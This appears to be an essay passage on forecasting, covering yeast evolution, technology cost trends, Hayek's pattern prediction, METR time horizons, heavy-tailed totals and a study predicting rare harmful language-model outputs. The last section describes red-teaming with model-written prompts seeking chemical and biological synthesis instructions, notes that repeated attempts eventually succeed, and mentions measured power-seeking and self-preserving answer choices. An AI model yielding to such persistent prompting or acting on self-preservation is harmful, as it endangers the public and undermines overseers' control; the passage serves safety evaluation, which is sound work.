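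The mutations were less predictable. Just over 100 evolved yeast clones carried 1,150 mutations, and all but four were at positions that no other clone had changed. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next mutation would almost certainly be at a new position. It would be less likely to count as new if mutations were grouped by gene, because 24 genes had changed in at least three clones, while chance would produce about four such genes.

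To find out why the gains were so regular, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues took many of the strains, deleted three genes whose loss seemed to help, and measured the benefit each time. The benefit shrank as the strain's fitness rose, and vanished in strains about 8 percent fitter than the original ancestor. Apart from small deviations, it did not depend on which mutations had made the strain fit. The populations were approaching the same fitness plateau, which they could reach through thousands of different sequences of mutations.

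The pattern seems to hold widely in yeast. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, followed more than 18,000 populations that each started with one gene missing, and found that fitness predicted their adaptation almost perfectly. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, argue that we should expect diminishing returns whenever a trait depends on many interacting parts. In a very fit strain, most of the parts already work well together, so a random change has less to improve and more to disrupt.

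All of this concerns fitness in the environment where the yeast evolved. How the same strains will grow elsewhere is a separate question. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, discuss a recent yeast study in which growth in other environments was also fairly predictable, apparently because the selected mutations had affected only a few underlying traits. They note that one might have expected the mutations' effects there to be much more random.

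### Falling prices

Technology has no founder strain or fixed medium, but its costs often follow trends. Two rules for these trends are especially popular. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

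Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data available at a past date and comparing them with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error grew by about 2.5 percent on their scale for each additional year ahead, according to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

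When the two rules agree about a technology, that gives little reassurance that their forecasts are right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast is too high or too low, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. Her expected squared error, in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

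(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, an error she repeats every year. The factor in front is there because she also has to estimate the size of the shocks.

A hypothetical technology has fallen in cost by about 10 percent a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about the same size.

| Years ahead | Forecast cost, as a share of today's | Range of one typical error | Chance that the cost is higher than today |
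|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81–101% | 17% |
| 5 | 61% | 47–79% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 24–55% | 1% |

The forecaster is much surer that the cost will be lower in ten years than that it will be lower next year, because the trend adds up every year while the shocks partly cancel. However, she is less sure of the exact cost in ten years.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to milk, with thousands of hindcasts. Once they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility and allowed for shocks that tend to persist, the errors followed roughly the same distribution across very different products and forecast horizons. They could then estimate, for example, that solar panels had about a 5 percent chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Costs that fell faster also tended to fall more erratically. Transistor costs fell by about 40 percent in a typical year,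 with shocks more than ten times as large as those for milk.

The choice of technologies makes these forecasts look somewhat safer than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs rose. Anyone who expected it to follow the usual pattern would have been badly wrong, but experts did no better, and for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

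Trend forecasts also don't identify the next important invention. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and judged the forecasts poor. It suggests instead watching components that are already improving fast, such as computer chips, and asking what they will soon make affordable.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

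In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished predicting particular events from *pattern prediction*, which means predicting only that a certain kind of order will appear. Natural selection was his main example. Biologists can't use the theory to predict which species will evolve, but it rules out a great deal, such as horses suddenly starting to give birth to foals with wings.

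In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek compared the economy to a ball game between players of similar skill. Someone who knew every player's state of attention and the condition of their hearts, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect those facts, so an observer can at most know the rules and say what kinds of play to expect. Hayek insisted that such predictions can still turn out to be false, and Yudkowsky uses the same test to judge whether a forecast is worth anything.

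The yeast forecast is a good pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. It is based on the fact that each mutation helps less in a fitter strain, and it doesn't specify which mutations will occur. The price forecasts fit his idea less well. A fitted line doesn't explain why costs fall, so forecasters can't use it to tell which technologies will follow it. In Hayek's ball game, a spectator can't predict the winner because the players are about equally skilled.

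### Trends in AI capability

The best-known trend of this sort in AI is the growth in METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. A forecaster extending that line, with a doubling every 207 days, would have predicted a little over three hours for a model released at the beginning of February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out then, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours. The forecaster would have been right that horizons would grow, but the prediction would have been too low by a factor of nearly four.

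The line had become steeper. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later lowered some recent models' values by up to 20 percent. Other 2026 estimates are about four months, including those from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute used the horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Even a four-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of only about seven hours for February 2026. Comparing two models is a rough test, because METR's estimate for any single model has a wide margin of error.

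In Farmer and Lafond's terms, the forecaster misjudged the trend, an error that grows with every month she looks ahead. She now can't properly check the new trend. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had already put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon may still be doubling every four months, or faster or slower.

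Panels of people have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

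AI may not always progress faster than the trend line. A forecaster who drew a steeper line in 2022 might have been just as wrong, and nobody knows which of today's trends will bend. But a forecaster who relied on METR's line would at least have had a number to correct, while a panel that gave an event a probability of a few percent learns little more than that it was surprised.

### When one artifact decides the total

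A forecaster may care more about the total value of all the artifacts than about the best one. Suppose she wants to forecast how much money a million programs will save. If their savings are independent and no single program accounts for much of the total, the individual errors largely cancel. The relative error in the total shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of programs, so it is around 0.001 for a million.

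This changes if the savings have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few extreme cases can make up a large share of the total. In a common type of heavy tail, the chance that a program saves more than *x* falls off as *x*^(−α), where α is the *tail index*. If α is 1.2, the relative error in the total shrinks only as N^(−1/6). The table compares the two cases, leaving out constants that depend on the details.

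| Number of artifacts | No single artifact dominates | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

To halve her error, the forecaster needs four times as many artifacts without the heavy tail and 64 times as many with it.

Suppose every program saves at least $1 and the savings have a tail index of 1.2. The average saving is then $6, so a million programs should save about $6 million. In a typical run, the best program saves between $100,000 and $150,000, or about 2 percent of the total. But in one run out of a hundred, it saves more than $4.6 million, over three-quarters of the total the forecaster expected. She can't say beforehand which program this will be or whether her run will contain one.

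This also makes small samples misleading. The largest saving among 1,000 programs is typically a few hundred dollars, but about a third of the average saving of $6 comes from programs that save more than that, which most samples of 1,000 will miss. If the forecaster multiplies her sample's total saving by 1,000 to forecast the saving from a million programs, her forecast will usually be too low, but it will be far too high if the sample happens to contain a program with a very large saving. The problem is worse when the tail index is 1 or less, because there is no finite average and the total saving per program keeps growing with the number of programs.

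A real generator's impact can be concentrated in the same way. When Google DeepMind launched AlphaEvolve, it credited one job-scheduling program from the system with recovering 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. Most of the value came from where Google could use the program. An equally clever program for scheduling jobs on one laptop would have saved almost nothing, and a forecaster could not have seen the difference in any sample of other programs' test scores.

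Shared causes also keep errors from averaging out, even without a heavy tail. If all the savings depend on the price of electricity, and the forecaster's estimate of that price is off by 10 percent, her total will be off by about 10 percent no matter how many programs she adds up.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they try to predict a model's worst behavior. They may test a model on a thousand prompts, but people will send it billions. A behavior that never appeared in the test can turn up soon after release, and a single case may do serious harm.

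Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that fails to get a harmful answer on one try may get one once in 10,000 tries. They call a prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. This probability can show that one prompt came much closer than another to getting a harmful answer, even if neither got one.

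They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. If the worst of *n* prompts has probability Q(*n*), their rule is

−log Q(*n*) ∝ *n*^(−c),

where *c* is a constant they fit from the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −log Q by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, so the factor is 1.5.

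| Prompts | Chance that the worst one succeeds on a try | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

The rule comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of any distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into the score −log(−log *p*) and assume one of these shapes, the Gumbel. The top scores then lie on a straight line when plotted against log *n*.

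For their main test, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 others. The table compares their forecasts, which fit a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler method that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. The numbers are average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

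| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts for the worst prompt came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, that rose to 86 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large, though mostly among probabilities so small that the difference hardly mattered in absolute terms. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. In a safety test, it is better to forecast too high than too low, because a low forecast falsely reassures people.

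The last row of the table is a total over all prompts, calculated with the formula for repeated tries but with a different chance of success for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because many tiny chances add up. Someone with enough attempts would eventually get the harmful answer, though nobody could predict which attempt would work.

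Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence, or a key word in it, as a stand-in for harm. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, but a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it does when it acts on its own.

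The method assumes that prompts in the test and after release come from the same source. People who want harmful answers will change their prompts when the first ones fail, just as the program that beat KataGo kept training until it found a weakness. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest updating the forecast with data from real use after release. That would help with gradual changes, but not when someone finds a new approach and shares it the same day.

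They also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the sample. They think the line on their plot would need to be only slightly longer to reach billions of prompts. They may be right, but the line rests on ten points, and in their own experiments on choosing between two prompt-writing models, the forecasts tended to be too high by a larger margin at longer ranges. A forecaster who extends the line from a thousand prompts to a billion is relying on the shape of a tail that no one has observed.
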